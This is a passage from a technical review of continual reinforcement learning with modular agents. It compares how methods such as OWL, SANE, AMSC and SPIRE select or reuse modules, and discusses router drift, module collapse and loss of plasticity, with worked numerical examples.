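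The maze results are harder to interpret. On five MiniGrid mazes, OWL scored 0.85 with the task label and 0.59 without it, while the shared-replay network scored 0.01. On a second set, in which two of the five tasks also involved a key and a door, OWL scored 0.60 with the label and 0.63 without it. Choosing heads at random also worked well. The bandit's advantage over random choice had a p-value of 0.06 on the first set, which Kessler and colleagues call significant although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference on the second set was not significant.

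So OWL may owe much of its success in the mazes to switching between heads, whether or not it identifies the task. An agent that switches between several policies can wander around a wall that would block it if it followed only one. The ablations are consistent with this. Removing EWC damaged the old skills, and OWL then did better with the bandit than with the correct label (0.49 against 0.45 on one set, 0.50 against 0.40 on the other).

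Kessler and colleagues also tried selecting the head with the highest predicted value, but this failed, probably because a head trained on another task can wrongly predict a high value.

### SANE's modules score themselves

*Self-Activating Neural Ensembles for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Powers, Xing and Gupta, 2022) removed task labels and boundaries from training too. Its system, SANE, detects changes and recognizes old tasks by itself. It handles the third decision crudely, by starting each new module as a copy of the module that was active when performance dropped.

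Each SANE module has its own policy, replay buffer and critic. The critic is a network that predicts the total reward v the module will earn and the likely size u of the error in that prediction. At the start of an episode, SANE computes an optimistic estimate, v + αu, for every module. The module with the highest estimate acts for the whole episode, and only that module trains on the results.

To detect changes, each module also keeps an anchor, which is a frozen copy of its critic from when the module was created. Suppose the anchor predicts 8 and α is 1. If the current critic predicts 5 with an uncertainty of 2, even the optimistic estimate is only 7, so SANE creates a new module. If the uncertainty is 4, the optimistic estimate is 9 and nothing happens. If even the pessimistic estimate is higher than the anchor's prediction, the policy has presumably improved, so SANE updates the anchor.

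Powers and colleagues tested SANE on four or five levels from each of three Procgen games, repeating each sequence three times. They compared it with CLEAR, a single network that keeps training on a random sample of its past experience. On CORA's forgetting scale, where higher is worse, SANE scored 4.4 to CLEAR's 7.7 in *Climber*, and 5.5 to CLEAR's 7.6 in *Fruitbot*. The gap was larger in *Miner*, where SANE scored −0.2 and CLEAR scored 6.3, but every run of SANE failed to learn one of the four levels.

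A version of SANE that used the label to look up a separate module for each level had forgetting of −0.6, −0.9 and 0.3 in the three games. Nearly all of SANE's forgetting in *Climber* and *Fruitbot* therefore came from how it chose, created and merged modules.

SANE selects modules by predicted value, the approach that failed in OWL's mazes. It can work for SANE because the levels already look different in the first frame, so a module's critic can lower its estimate for levels where the module does badly and keep a high estimate for levels where it does well. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that SANE is limited to tasks the agent can distinguish immediately.

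### AMSC compares tasks by their experience

Nath and colleagues concentrated on the third decision. Their mask-reusing agent, AMSC (Adaptive Mask Selection and Composition), receives a signal when each task begins and ends, and it trains a new mask every time. During testing, the task label determines which finished mask to load. What AMSC decides for itself is which old masks to mix into the new one, and in what proportions:

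1. The agent starts the task with only the new mask and collects experience.
2. It samples a batch of recent steps, each consisting of a state, an action and a reward, and condenses the batch into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the task.
3. It averages this with its previous embedding of the task and measures the similarity to the stored embedding of every finished task.
4. It converts the similarities into weights and drops the weak matches.
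5. It mixes the selected masks with the new one, continues training the new one, and regularly repeats steps 2 to 4.

AMSC makes an embedding from 50 reference points, which it draws at random once and keeps fixed. It matches the batch to these points in the way that minimizes the total squared distance, then records how far and in which direction each point has to move. Suppose each step were a single number and there were two reference points, at 0.2 and 0.8. A batch of 1 and 3 moves them by 0.8 and 2.2. A second task with a batch of 1.2 and 3 moves them by 1.0 and 2.2, and a third with −1 and 0.5 moves them by −1.2 and −0.3. AMSC compares the directions of these lists by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The first task has a similarity of nearly 1 to the second and −0.56 to the third.

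AMSC then rescales the similarities to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and applies sparsemax, which subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the remaining values add up to 1. Similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 become scores of 1.15, 0.82, −0.82 and −1.15. With a threshold of 0.49, the weights are 0.66, 0.34, 0 and 0. A softmax would have given the two poor matches about 12% of the weight.

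If AMSC selects m old masks, the new mask gets 1/(m + 1) of the mixture and the old masks share the rest. In the example, the new mask gets 0.33 and the two old masks get 0.44 and 0.22. Before mixing, AMSC scales every mask's scores to the same overall size so that a mask with large scores doesn't count for more than its weight.

Like the softmax that Doya and colleagues used, sparsemax can't reject every candidate, so it always selects at least one old mask, however poor the match. After a single task, that task's mask always gets half of the mixture. Nath and colleagues leave the question of when to reuse nothing to future work.

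### What the tests of AMSC found

Nath and colleagues used two task sequences in which new skills build on old ones. CT28 has 28 CT-graph tasks in four families, each with its own set of images. Within a family, the solution to one task is the beginning of the solution to the next. By the time the agent reaches the deepest tasks, it has at least 24 finished masks to choose from, only six of them from the same family as the current task. MG16 has 16 MiniGrid tasks, also in four families. Within a family, each task adds a room to the one before, and each family draws walls, floors and doors differently.

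AMSC's average score during training (the area under the curve) and its forward transfer were both 0.94 on CT28. On MG16, the average score was 0.73 and forward transfer was 0.54.

The MG16 result was obtained by computing each embedding from a batch of 1,024 steps, and it depends on that batch size. With four other sizes, the area was between 0.54 and 0.63 and transfer was between 0.23 and 0.43. The paper does not report how the researchers chose 1,024. Learning the mask weights by gradient descent, with half of the mixture initially reserved for the new mask, gave an area of 0.55 and transfer of 0.23. AMSC's advantage over that method disappears with batches of 128 steps.

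The researchers changed one part of AMSC at a time. Each cell gives the area under the curve, then forward transfer.

| Version | CT28 | MG16 |
|---|---|---|
| AMSC | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.73 / 0.54 |
| Learned weights for the selected masks | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.60 / 0.33 |
| Equal weights for the selected masks | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.41 |
| Only the best match | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.39 |
| First selection kept throughout | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.63 / 0.42 |
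| Masks not scaled to the same size | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.59 / 0.21 |
| Randomly selected masks | 0.35 / 0.13 | 0.36 / 0.08 |

Random selection used the same number of masks with the same weights, so the collapse shows that the agent's choice of masks matters. The other changes hurt performance much less, and some of those differences may be noise. On MG16, for example, paired tests found no significant effect from using only the best match (p = 0.84) or from leaving out the scaling (p = 0.73 for the area).

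Nath and colleagues also checked whether similarity identifies useful masks. They trained agents on each task with the help of one other policy at a time and measured the gain in the area under the curve. The correlation between similarity and this gain was 0.67 on the deeper CT28 tasks and 0.48 on MG16. AMSC's first selection in a task included the most helpful old policy in 98% of cases on CT28 and 84% on MG16, compared with 47% and 41% expected from random choice.

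An agent that selected masks by the measured gains did worse than AMSC on CT28 (0.82 and 0.72). The gains come from policies tested one at a time, and masks that help individually may not help together.

The CT28 and MG16 sequences suit a method based on similarity. Rewards are rare in both, so batches differ mostly in what the agent sees and does. Tasks in the same family look alike and have compatible solutions. AMSC has therefore shown that it can find related tasks by their appearance, but these sequences hardly test what happens when two tasks look alike and need conflicting solutions.

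On the ten robot-arm tasks of CW10, AMSC's forward transfer was −1.21, against 0.12 for learned mask weights. Nath and colleagues attribute this mainly to AMSC's use of the same proportions in every layer. The learned weights varied by layer, giving the new mask about 87% of the mixture in the middle layers of the policy and only 1% in part of the output layer. By the last task, AMSC was also giving old masks 78% of the mixture on average, compared with 46% for the learned weights. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't yet tested a version of AMSC with separate proportions for each layer. The rewards may also matter, because CW10 gives frequent rewards for partial progress, which can be used to train the weights from the start, whereas CT28 provides little to train them on until the agent finds the goal.

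The figure of −1.21 also understates how well AMSC performed. Its area under the curve was 0.48, higher than the 0.41 for agents trained from scratch and not significantly different from the 0.53 for learned weights. AMSC averaged 0.95 on two tasks but received transfer scores of −3.27 and −4.67 on them because the baseline was nearly perfect. It also scored −1.62 on the first task, where there is nothing to reuse, so part of the deficit comes from training masks rather than selecting them.

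### How the earlier systems did in the same tests

Nath and colleagues ran OWL, SANE, CompoNet and two forms of replay on the same sequences. One form keeps a random sample of old experience and the other keeps the most surprising steps. Each cell gives the area under the curve, forward transfer and forgetting.

| Method | CT28 | MG16 |
|---|---|---|
| OWL | 0.15 / −0.31 / 0.18 | 0.21 / −0.29 / 0.22 |
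| SANE | 0.46 / 0.37 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.18 / 0.00 |
| CompoNet | 0.69 / 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.31 / −0.85 / 0.00 |
| Replay, random sample | 0.88 / 0.87 / 0.09 | 0.63 / 0.20 / 0.07 |
| Replay, surprising steps | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.54 | 0.42 / −0.13 / 0.51 |
| AMSC | 0.94 / 0.94 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.54 / 0.00 |

CompoNet showed no forgetting because its earlier modules stay frozen, but on MG16 it learned new tasks much more slowly than an agent starting from scratch. SANE also showed no forgetting, but in this retest it received the task boundaries, copied a module at each one, froze the old modules and had room for one module per task. It never had to detect a change or merge modules, which were the sources of its forgetting in the original study. OWL did forget, but the scores don't show how much of this came from damage to its shared layers and how much from poor choices of head.

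Replay of surprising steps learned as fast as AMSC on CT28 but forgot more than half of what it had learned. Replay of a random sample came close to AMSC on CT28 with little forgetting, and the two did not differ significantly in area or transfer. On MG16, AMSC was clearly better at learning new tasks.

### False alarms and missed changes

AMSC would need to detect task changes to work without being given task boundaries, and every such detector makes two kinds of error. A false alarm creates an unnecessary module. If the detector misses a change, the old module keeps training on the new task, which overwrites what the module had learned.

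A stricter test for change reduces false alarms but allows more training on the wrong module before the agent reacts. If an agent checks after every episode, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will create about ten unnecessary modules in a 1,000-episode task. If it waits for two alarms in a row, and false alarms are independent, it will create about one unnecessary module per ten such tasks, but it will train the wrong module for at least one more episode after each real change.

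A false alarm does little harm if the old module survives. In TouchStream, the controller went straight back to the old module after a false cue. But when storage is limited, unnecessary modules can cause forgetting. In a run of SANE on five *Fruitbot* levels that Powers and colleagues examined, there was room for eight modules, but SANE created more than 250. After each real change, the critic's estimate fell gradually and crossed the threshold repeatedly, creating another module each time. To make room, SANE repeatedly merged the two modules whose stored images looked most alike. Some merges were harmless, but one combined the module for the last level with a module descended from one that suited a different level, and the agent lost the skill.

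SANE can also miss a task change when the old policy happens to get more reward on the new task. It treats the increase as progress, raises its estimate of expected reward and continues to train the same module.

### Tasks that look the same

If two tasks start with the same observation, no detector can distinguish them by observation alone. In the four-room world, the agent sees the same square whether the goal is below or to the left. SANE would compute the same scores in both tasks and pick the same module, and that module would be wrong for one of them.

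OWL's errors do carry information about rewards, but it can arrive late. For example, a head for the wrong task might predict a reward of 1 for entering a goal three steps away, with later rewards discounted by 0.9 per step. Its estimates along the route are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. After the first step the agent has received no reward, and the discounted estimate for the next state is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which matches the previous estimate, so the error is zero. The second step also produces no error. The error jumps to 1 only when the agent enters the predicted goal and receives no reward.

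*SPIRE* (Jia, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent run a short experiment, and makes all three decisions without labels or boundaries. Each established module predicts the results of the agent's actions, and the agent tracks whether the active module's errors are unusually large for that module. Large errors trigger up to 24 test actions rather than an immediate switch. In these tests, the agent pushes alternately in the positive and negative direction along each axis of movement and records how the reward changes. It runs the same tests whenever it is in a starting position that several tasks share. Learning stops during the tests so that a wrong guess can't overwrite a module.

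The results form a signature. If pushing right raises the reward and pushing up makes no difference, the signature might be (1, 0). SPIRE compares it with the signatures of earlier tasks and brings back the module that matches. If none matches and a slot is free, it starts a new module. For a new task, it looks for two old modules whose signatures add up to roughly the new one. For example, a task that requires moving diagonally has the signature (0.7, 0.7), which points the same way as (1, 1), the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If no pair is close enough, SPIRE reuses nothing, an option that AMSC lacks.

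In three simulated control problems, SPIRE needed about 40% fewer interactions than a new controller to learn a task that was the sum of two earlier ones, which is exactly the kind of relation SPIRE searches for. The test actions also need a reward that responds to small movements. In a maze that gives a reward only at the goal, the test actions would usually all return zero and every task would have the same signature, so the agent would still have to walk to where the goal might be.

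## Can the switching controller itself forget?

SPIRE chooses modules by comparing test results with stored signatures, but many modular agents use a learned gate, such as the voting controller in TouchStream. The gate is a small neural network. All tasks share its weights, and the agent trains them on the current task, so the gate is prone to the same forgetting that the modules are meant to prevent. Later training can change which modules the gate selects for an old task. This is router drift, and it can make the agent lose a skill even though every module is intact.

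### A gate that forgets while its modules stay frozen

Suppose a linear gate chooses between two frozen modules. Module A solves task one and fails task two, and module B does the reverse. The gate computes a score

s = v1x1 + v2x2

and picks A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The probability it gives to A is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which is what a softmax over two modules amounts to.

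Task one has the input (1, 1), and training on it has left the gate with weights (1, 1). The score is 2, so A gets a probability of 0.88. Task two has the input (1, 0). Its score is 1, so the gate starts by picking A, which is wrong. Each training step then lowers v1 by the probability that the gate still gives to A. (This is gradient descent on −log of B's probability, with a step size of 1.)

| Steps on task two | Gate weights | Task one | Task two |
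|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 1) | 2.00, picks A | 1.00, picks A |
| 2 | (−0.30, 1) | 0.70, picks A | −0.30, picks B |
| 4 | (−1.05, 1) | −0.05, picks B | −1.05, picks B |

After two steps the gate selects the correct module for both tasks. But A still has a probability of 0.43 on task two, so training keeps pushing v1 down, and after four steps the gate sends task one to B as well. The agent now fails task one completely, though it would still succeed if an experimenter supplied the task label and loaded module A directly.

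The gate has enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (−2, 4) give scores of 2 and −2. Training on task two never reaches these weights because x2 is zero in that task, which leaves v2 unchanged.

### Evidence from supervised learning

Vyas (2025), in *MoB*, calls this problem "gater forgetting" and replaces the gate with an auction. MoB stands for Mixture of Bidders. For each batch of training examples, every expert computes a bid:

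bid = α × (loss on the batch) + β × (forgetting cost)

The lowest bidder wins, and only the winner trains on the batch. The forgetting cost is the sum of the EWC importance scores of the expert's weights, so it raises every bid from an expert that has already learned a lot. Suppose α and β are 1, expert A has learned the digits 0 and 1 and has a forgetting cost of 0.5, and expert B is new and has a forgetting cost of 0. On more zeros and ones, A's loss is 0.1 and B's is 2.3, so A wins with a bid of 0.6 against B's 2.3. On twos and threes, A's loss is 6 and B's is still 2.3, so B wins with a bid of 2.3 against A's 6.5.

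In the auction Vyas uses, the winner pays the second-lowest bid, which makes honest bidding the best strategy. But the experts here calculate their bids with a fixed formula and cannot misreport them, so in practice only the rule that the lowest bid wins matters.

Vyas tested four experts on handwritten digits split into five tasks of two digits each, with five random starts:

| Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
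|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 19.8% | 0.998 |
| Experts with a learned gate | 19.5% | 0.993 |
| Single network with EWC | 28.0% | 0.858 |
| Experts with random assignment | 46.2% | 0.119 |
| MoB | 88.8% | 0.119 |

The model with a learned gate scored about as well as a system that could perform only the last of the five tasks. Vyas blames the gate but does not state that this model's experts were frozen, so they may have forgotten too. Random assignment led to practically the same forgetting as the auction, which suggests that the auction helped mainly by giving each expert material it could learn well. The bids also depend on the correct answers, which a deployed system doesn't have, and Vyas does not explain how MoB picks an expert at test time.

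Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, separated the two kinds of forgetting in a language model that answers questions about images and uses a router to blend small add-on experts. They trained the model on eight tasks in sequence and saved the router after each one. They then tested the later routers on task one, keeping the experts and internal representations fixed as they were for that task. Accuracy fell by between 0.8% and 2.1%, and only the change of router could have caused this loss. The loss did not grow steadily, and the later routers' choices still overlapped with the original ones by 91% to 93%.

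That is a small part of the forgetting in such systems. An unprotected baseline in the same study lost 11.9 points on the first task by the end of the sequence. Xie and colleagues also ran the reverse test, freezing the later experts and retraining only the router on task one. Accuracy did not return to its original level, so the experts themselves had lost some of the skill.

Even so, limiting how much the router changed raised the average final accuracy over all eight tasks from 50.6% to 61.3%, far more than expected from the swap test. This is probably because the router also selects which experts train on a new task. A stable router can keep new tasks away from the experts that old tasks rely on.

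Freezing the old experts doesn't prevent forgetting caused by the router. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning*, studied image classifiers that add an expert for each task and freeze the earlier ones. The router shifted some of the routing weight for old classes to later experts that had never trained on them. Penalizing such shifts raised final accuracy from 75.2% to 78.6% on one ten-task sequence and from 57.9% to 59.7% on another. The old experts were frozen with or without the penalty, so the gains cannot have come from protecting their parameters.

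Large language models provide some counter-evidence. In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models on 400 billion tokens (fragments of text) of English, then on 200 billion tokens of German or computer code. The models were surprisingly robust to the change, even without replay. With 30% to 40% replay, the strongest type nearly matched a model trained on all the data together. It averaged 53.6% on English tests after German, compared with 53.9% for the jointly trained model, and 53.7% after code, compared with 54.8%. These routers choose experts separately for every token and spread the tokens widely across experts, so they may be less likely to change all their choices at once than a gate that assigns one module to a whole task.

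### Drift within a single training run

In reinforcement learning of large language models, "router drift" has a different meaning. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, use it for a mismatch between the experts the router picks when the model generates an answer and those it picks when the model trains on that answer. The choices can differ because generation and training run in separate programs that round numbers differently, and because the weights may have changed several times in between. Training then adjusts experts that did not help to produce the answer. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) found that about 10% of routers chose different experts in training than in generation.

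Jin and colleagues measure the mismatch by comparing how often each expert was active during generation and during training. If three experts handled shares of (0.5, 0.5, 0) during generation and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) during training, the drift in that layer is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.2. They average the drift over the layers and discard the 8% of answers with the most drift. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, with generation and training running in parallel, discarding these answers raised the average best accuracy from 59.9% to 65.4%.

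This experiment has no earlier task, so it measures the stability of learning rather than the retention of a skill. A low drift score would not rule out forgetting, because after training on a new task, both programs could agree perfectly on the wrong experts for an old one. In both drift and forgetting, hard selection can turn a small change in a score into a different choice of expert.

### Collapse and moving targets

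A controller can also fail by sending nearly everything to one or two modules, which researchers call module collapse. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) explains that collapse reinforces itself because a module that does slightly better at the start is used more often, so it gets more training and improves further.

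Suppose modules A and B start with average rewards of 0.2 and 0.1, and each gains 0.05 for every 100 times the router selects it. If the router picks the currently better module nine times out of ten, A reaches 0.65 after 1,000 choices and B only 0.15. B might have become the better module with enough practice, but the growing gap in reward increasingly favors choosing A. The same problem occurs with stored skills in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an agent may end up using only one skill, or several that all do the same thing.

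In a task sequence, collapse undoes the benefit of having modules. If one trainable module handles every task, the agent is doing sequential fine-tuning. If the favored module is frozen, a new module may be used too little to learn anything.

The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) describes the usual remedies, which reward varied choices or penalize an uneven load. But balancing can itself cause forgetting. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) continued training a language model on computer code and found that the two methods that balanced the load best also led to more forgetting of the original data. A strong balancer moves tokens to experts that the router would not have chosen.

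Training the controller and the modules together also brings back the "chicken and egg" problem of shared parts, since each has to adapt to the other while the other is still changing. Rosenbaum and colleagues report that early training sometimes never stabilizes, leaving the network no better than chance. In their experience, a lower learning rate for the router often helps, though not in every setting.

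The controller's estimates of how well each module performs also go out of date. Suppose it tried module B in a certain situation, got a poor result and stopped using B there. B may since have improved through training in other situations, but the controller's estimate stays low because it no longer selects B in that one. Freezing finished modules prevents this for them, but the newest module keeps changing until its task ends.

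### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to stop training the gate. In the worked example, stopping after two steps would have preserved performance on both tasks. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* that, with linear regression experts, the gate's updates must eventually stop for the system to converge. Their tasks recur from a fixed pool, so the gate can learn about all of them before its training stops. If an agent instead meets its tasks one after another, a gate frozen after task five cannot learn when to use module six.

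An agent can instead store one controller per task. *Continual Adaptation for Autonomous Driving with the Mixture of Progressive Experts Network* (2025) trains a new gating network with each new branch. Later training doesn't change the old gates, but the agent has to know which gate to load before it can choose a module. Storage also grows quickly if each gate scores every module available when it is trained. With 4,096 input features and one new module per task, the gates for 100 tasks need about 20.7 million weights, compared with 410,000 for a single shared gate.

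Replay for the controller uses a single gate. The agent stores some of the gate's old inputs along with the modules that worked, and mixes them into later training. In the worked example, replaying the input (1, 1) with the answer A would raise v2 and let the gate separate the tasks. The stored inputs can be much smaller than full records of experience. Rosenbaum and colleagues warn that a router's stored experience becomes invalid whenever the modules change, so replay works best with frozen modules. Replay also ties an old task to its old module, even if a later one would do better.

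Penalties on changes in routing can work without the original data. For every old class, Guo and colleagues store the average routing and the mean and variance of the router's inputs at each layer. They generate artificial inputs from these statistics and penalize differences between the router's output and the stored routing. If a class had weights of (0.9, 0.1) before a third expert arrived, its target becomes (0.9, 0.1, 0). The zero keeps the new expert from affecting the old class, even if it would help. The penalty could also make the router less likely to use new experts for new classes, so Guo and colleagues added a second penalty, on overloading experts. With both penalties, final accuracy on the two sequences rose further, to 79.4% and 61.8%.

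Xie and colleagues restrict how the router's weights can move. They track the directions in which the router's inputs vary, because weight changes along rarely used directions hardly affect old choices. Orthogonal gradient descent works similarly, and in the worked example it would take the gate to weights such as (−2, 4), which solve both tasks. Xie and colleagues also allow changes along heavily used directions, but rescale them. Too much protection lowers accuracy as well: when they replaced the rescaling with a strict projection, average accuracy on a six-task sequence fell from 67.1% to 61.7%.

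The last option is to select modules without a shared learned gate, as in MoB's auction, SANE's self-scoring modules or AMSC's comparison of task embeddings. Training on a new task then cannot overwrite shared gate weights, because there are none. But the choices can still change if the modules that produce the scores change, and a rule that consults every module needs more computation as modules accumulate. A poor selection signal can also lead to poor choices, as SANE's unnecessary modules and harmful merges showed.

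### What has reached continual reinforcement learning

Experiments in continual reinforcement learning have tried some of these remedies. CompoNet in effect stores a controller per task, since each module's attention heads freeze along with it, and SANE and AMSC have no shared gate. But CompoNet and AMSC used task labels to load the right module or mask at test time, so their results provide little evidence about whether a shared gate would have forgotten. The router-swap test and the evidence above for replay and routing penalties come from supervised learning. TouchStream has a learned gate and learns by reinforcement, but its experiments ended before an old task returned.

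Researchers could easily adapt the swap test by saving the controller after each task, combining each saved version with the same frozen modules, and retesting the agent on the first task.

The losses could be much larger than 2.1%, because one wrong choice can affect everything that follows. Suppose a drifted controller has an independent 2% chance of picking the wrong module at each step, and a single wrong choice ruins the attempt. Over 100 steps, the agent would succeed about 13% of the time. If the controller chose once per episode with the same error rate, the agent would succeed 98% of the time but could not correct a bad choice partway through.

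## Can a modular agent keep learning without growing forever?

Storing a separate gate for each task prevents router drift the same way storing a separate module prevents forgetting, by adding a new part and leaving the old ones unchanged. An agent with limited memory can't keep adding parts indefinitely. Once it stops, it has to learn new tasks with weights it has already trained, and neural networks can become worse at learning the longer they train.

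### How a network loses plasticity

Loss of plasticity is a separate problem from catastrophic forgetting. A network can still perform its old tasks well but be unable to learn new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, paired 1,000 categories of photographs to make a long series of two-way classification tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy on new tasks meant the network was losing its ability to learn. Networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little or no better than a linear model.

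They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, changing the friction of the floor every two million steps. The robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction never changed, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. A module that trains long enough on a single task could therefore lose plasticity too.

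Dohare and colleagues found that during the decline, many of the networks' units became inactive, the weights kept growing, and the remaining units became more alike.

An inactive unit may never recover. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − 5) and its input x never exceeds 3. Its output is always 0 and would stay at 0 after a small change in its weights, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't change them. Large weights change proportionally less during training, since a step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by 0.1%. When units become alike, the network has fewer distinct features to build a new skill from. These changes could be symptoms of lost plasticity rather than causes, but *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, identifies inactive units as one cause, because methods that kept units active greatly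 reduced the loss of plasticity.

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, regularly replaces the units that contribute least. A unit's contribution at each step is

|activation| × Σ |outgoing weight|

and the algorithm keeps a running average of this number. A unit with an activation of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. When the algorithm replaces a unit, it gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes. It then protects the new unit for a fixed number of updates, since a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise be the first to go. Replacement is slow. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units lost about one unit every 200 updates.

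This kept the photograph classifier plastic over 5,000 tasks. With a small added penalty on large weights, it also largely preserved the robot's ability to adapt. The standard training techniques Adam, dropout and normalization made the loss of plasticity worse.

*MENTOR* (2024), a mixture-of-experts agent, perturbs its weights in response to inactive units. It keeps a fraction α = 1 − μβ of the weights' current values, within fixed limits, where β is the fraction of inactive units and μ is a chosen rate. With 10% of units inactive and μ = 2, it keeps 80%.

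Both methods are risky when an agent learns tasks in sequence. Continual backpropagation measures a unit's contribution on recent data, so a unit used only for an old task can appear useless while the agent is learning another. Replacing that unit would restore plasticity, but the agent would lose the old skill.

### Why new modules help

A newly initialized module has small, varied weights and mostly active units, so it starts with none of this damage. Dohare and colleagues compared a network that kept learning new categories of images with one retrained from scratch on the same categories. The continually trained network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 categories and was 5% less accurate after 100.

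A new module sometimes starts with weights copied from an earlier one. In CompoNet's game experiments, it inherits the image-processing weights, and in fine-tuning with saved copies, it inherits almost the whole network. Any loss of plasticity in the copied weights carries over to the next task, although sequences of seven or ten tasks may be too short for this to matter.

A frozen backbone no longer trains, so it can't lose plasticity, but it limits what new modules can learn. Suppose a backbone receives two numbers and passes on only their sum. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become 1, so a module that receives only this sum can't learn to treat them differently, however plastic it is.

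An agent with a fixed pool of modules eventually has to train some of them again. If it spreads 100 tasks over five modules, each module has to learn 20 tasks on average. If it freezes each module after one task, it has none left to train after five tasks. Experts that train together from the start have a similar problem, because no untrained expert is left for later tasks.

### Do mixtures of experts lose plasticity?

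Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPHERE*, found that they do. Their measure of plasticity is based on how training changes a network's outputs. A step that changes the output in one state usually changes it in others too. The empirical neural tangent kernel is a table that records, for every pair of states, how strongly their outputs change together. Linear algebra breaks this table down into independent patterns of change, each with a number showing how strongly training can move the outputs in that pattern. The effective number of patterns is

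effective rank = exp(−Σ p log p)

where p is each pattern's share of the total strength. If four patterns have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If their shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 1.2, and nearly every training step pushes the outputs in the same way. A new task that needs a different change will then be slow to learn.

Computing this table during training would be too expensive, so SPHERE adds a penalty on a simpler quantity. It takes the features in the last hidden layer of every expert, scales them by the expert's gate weight and joins them into one list of m features. The matrix A contains the average product of each pair of features over a batch of states. The penalty is

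Σ A_ij² − (Σ A_ii)² / m

where the first sum covers the whole matrix and the second only its diagonal. It is zero when all features are equally strong and uncorrelated. With two uncorrelated features of strengths 3 and 1, for example, the penalty is 10 − 16/2 = 2. With strengths of 2 and 2 it is 8 − 8 = 0, but if those two features also have an average product of 1, it rises to 2 again.

Luo and colleagues used PPO to train policies with ten experts, two of them active at a time, from five random starts. On HumanoidBench, a suite of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, a single network and three types of mixture all did worse when they learned five tasks in sequence than when they learned each from scratch. The effective rank also fell during the sequence. Adding the penalty to a mixture raised its average success by 50%, from 0.36 to 0.54. On the ten MetaWorld tasks of CW10, average success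 rose by 133%, which closed 52% of the gap between training in sequence and training separately.

Some of this improvement may have little to do with task changes, because the penalty also raised success on HumanoidBench by 36% when the agent learned each task separately. Luo and colleagues argue that plasticity declines within these long tasks too, which would fit the ant robot's collapse under constant friction. The penalty could also simply be a good way to train this kind of network.

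Applying the penalty to each expert separately gave a success rate of only 0.40, so much of the benefit seems to come from keeping different experts from learning the same features. However, the penalty does not protect old skills, and the experts keep training on every task.

The results of *Mixture of Experts in a Mixture of RL settings* (Willi, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024) were more favorable to mixtures than Luo and colleagues suggest when they cite this earlier study as evidence that mixtures deteriorate in a task sequence. Willi and colleagues trained PPO agents on simplified versions of *Space Invaders*, *Breakout* and *Asterix*, with ten million steps per game, and then repeated the sequence. All the mixtures they measured had fewer inactive units than a single network. The best agent had a complete network for each game and a hard-coded router that always chose the right one.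 That agent was also the only one that clearly retained its old policies.

A learned router that blended the experts did better than a single network in every game by the end, but retained little. When it returned to *Asterix*, its performance started near zero, although it finished higher than the first time. Giving the router the task label slightly reduced its performance. When agents trained on all three games in rapid alternation, this kind of router did about as well as the hard-coded one, so the difficulty seems to have come from long periods on a single game rather than from learning several games.

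These results are compatible with SPHERE if a mixture loses plasticity more slowly than a single network but still loses it. But much of the deterioration that Willi and colleagues saw was poor retention, which is not evidence of lost plasticity. Changing the order of the games gives better support for Luo and colleagues' reading. When *Breakout* came after *Asterix*, every agent except the one with the hard-coded router collapsed on *Breakout*. The agents might have adapted too closely to *Asterix*, which looks very different from the other two games.

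### When the previous task makes the next one harder

The *Breakout* collapse depended on which game came first, which a general loss of the network's ability to learn wouldn't explain. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues studied such effects in simulated robot-arm tasks in *Reset & Distill* (2024), published in final form in 2025 as *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Their SAC and PPO agents could easily learn to push an object past a wall when trained from scratch, but both completely failed to learn this task after learning to sweep an object into a hole. They then did much better on a third task, closing a window. If the network had lost its ability to learn, it should have failed at that too.

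The usual signs of lost plasticity were inconclusive. During the pushing task, the networks had many inactive units, but two of the other measures suggested that they were still plastic. With each of four methods designed to preserve plasticity, the agent still succeeded far less often than one starting from scratch. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was negative transfer, meaning that the agent's earlier learning made this particular task harder.

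To find out how common this is, they ran 780 two-task experiments, covering 39 combinations of task groups, two algorithms and ten random starts. The problem was generally worse with PPO than with SAC. With SAC, pushing tasks did little harm to later tasks but were hard to learn second. Sweeping tasks harmed later tasks and were harmed by earlier ones, while tasks that involved moving a plate showed neither effect.

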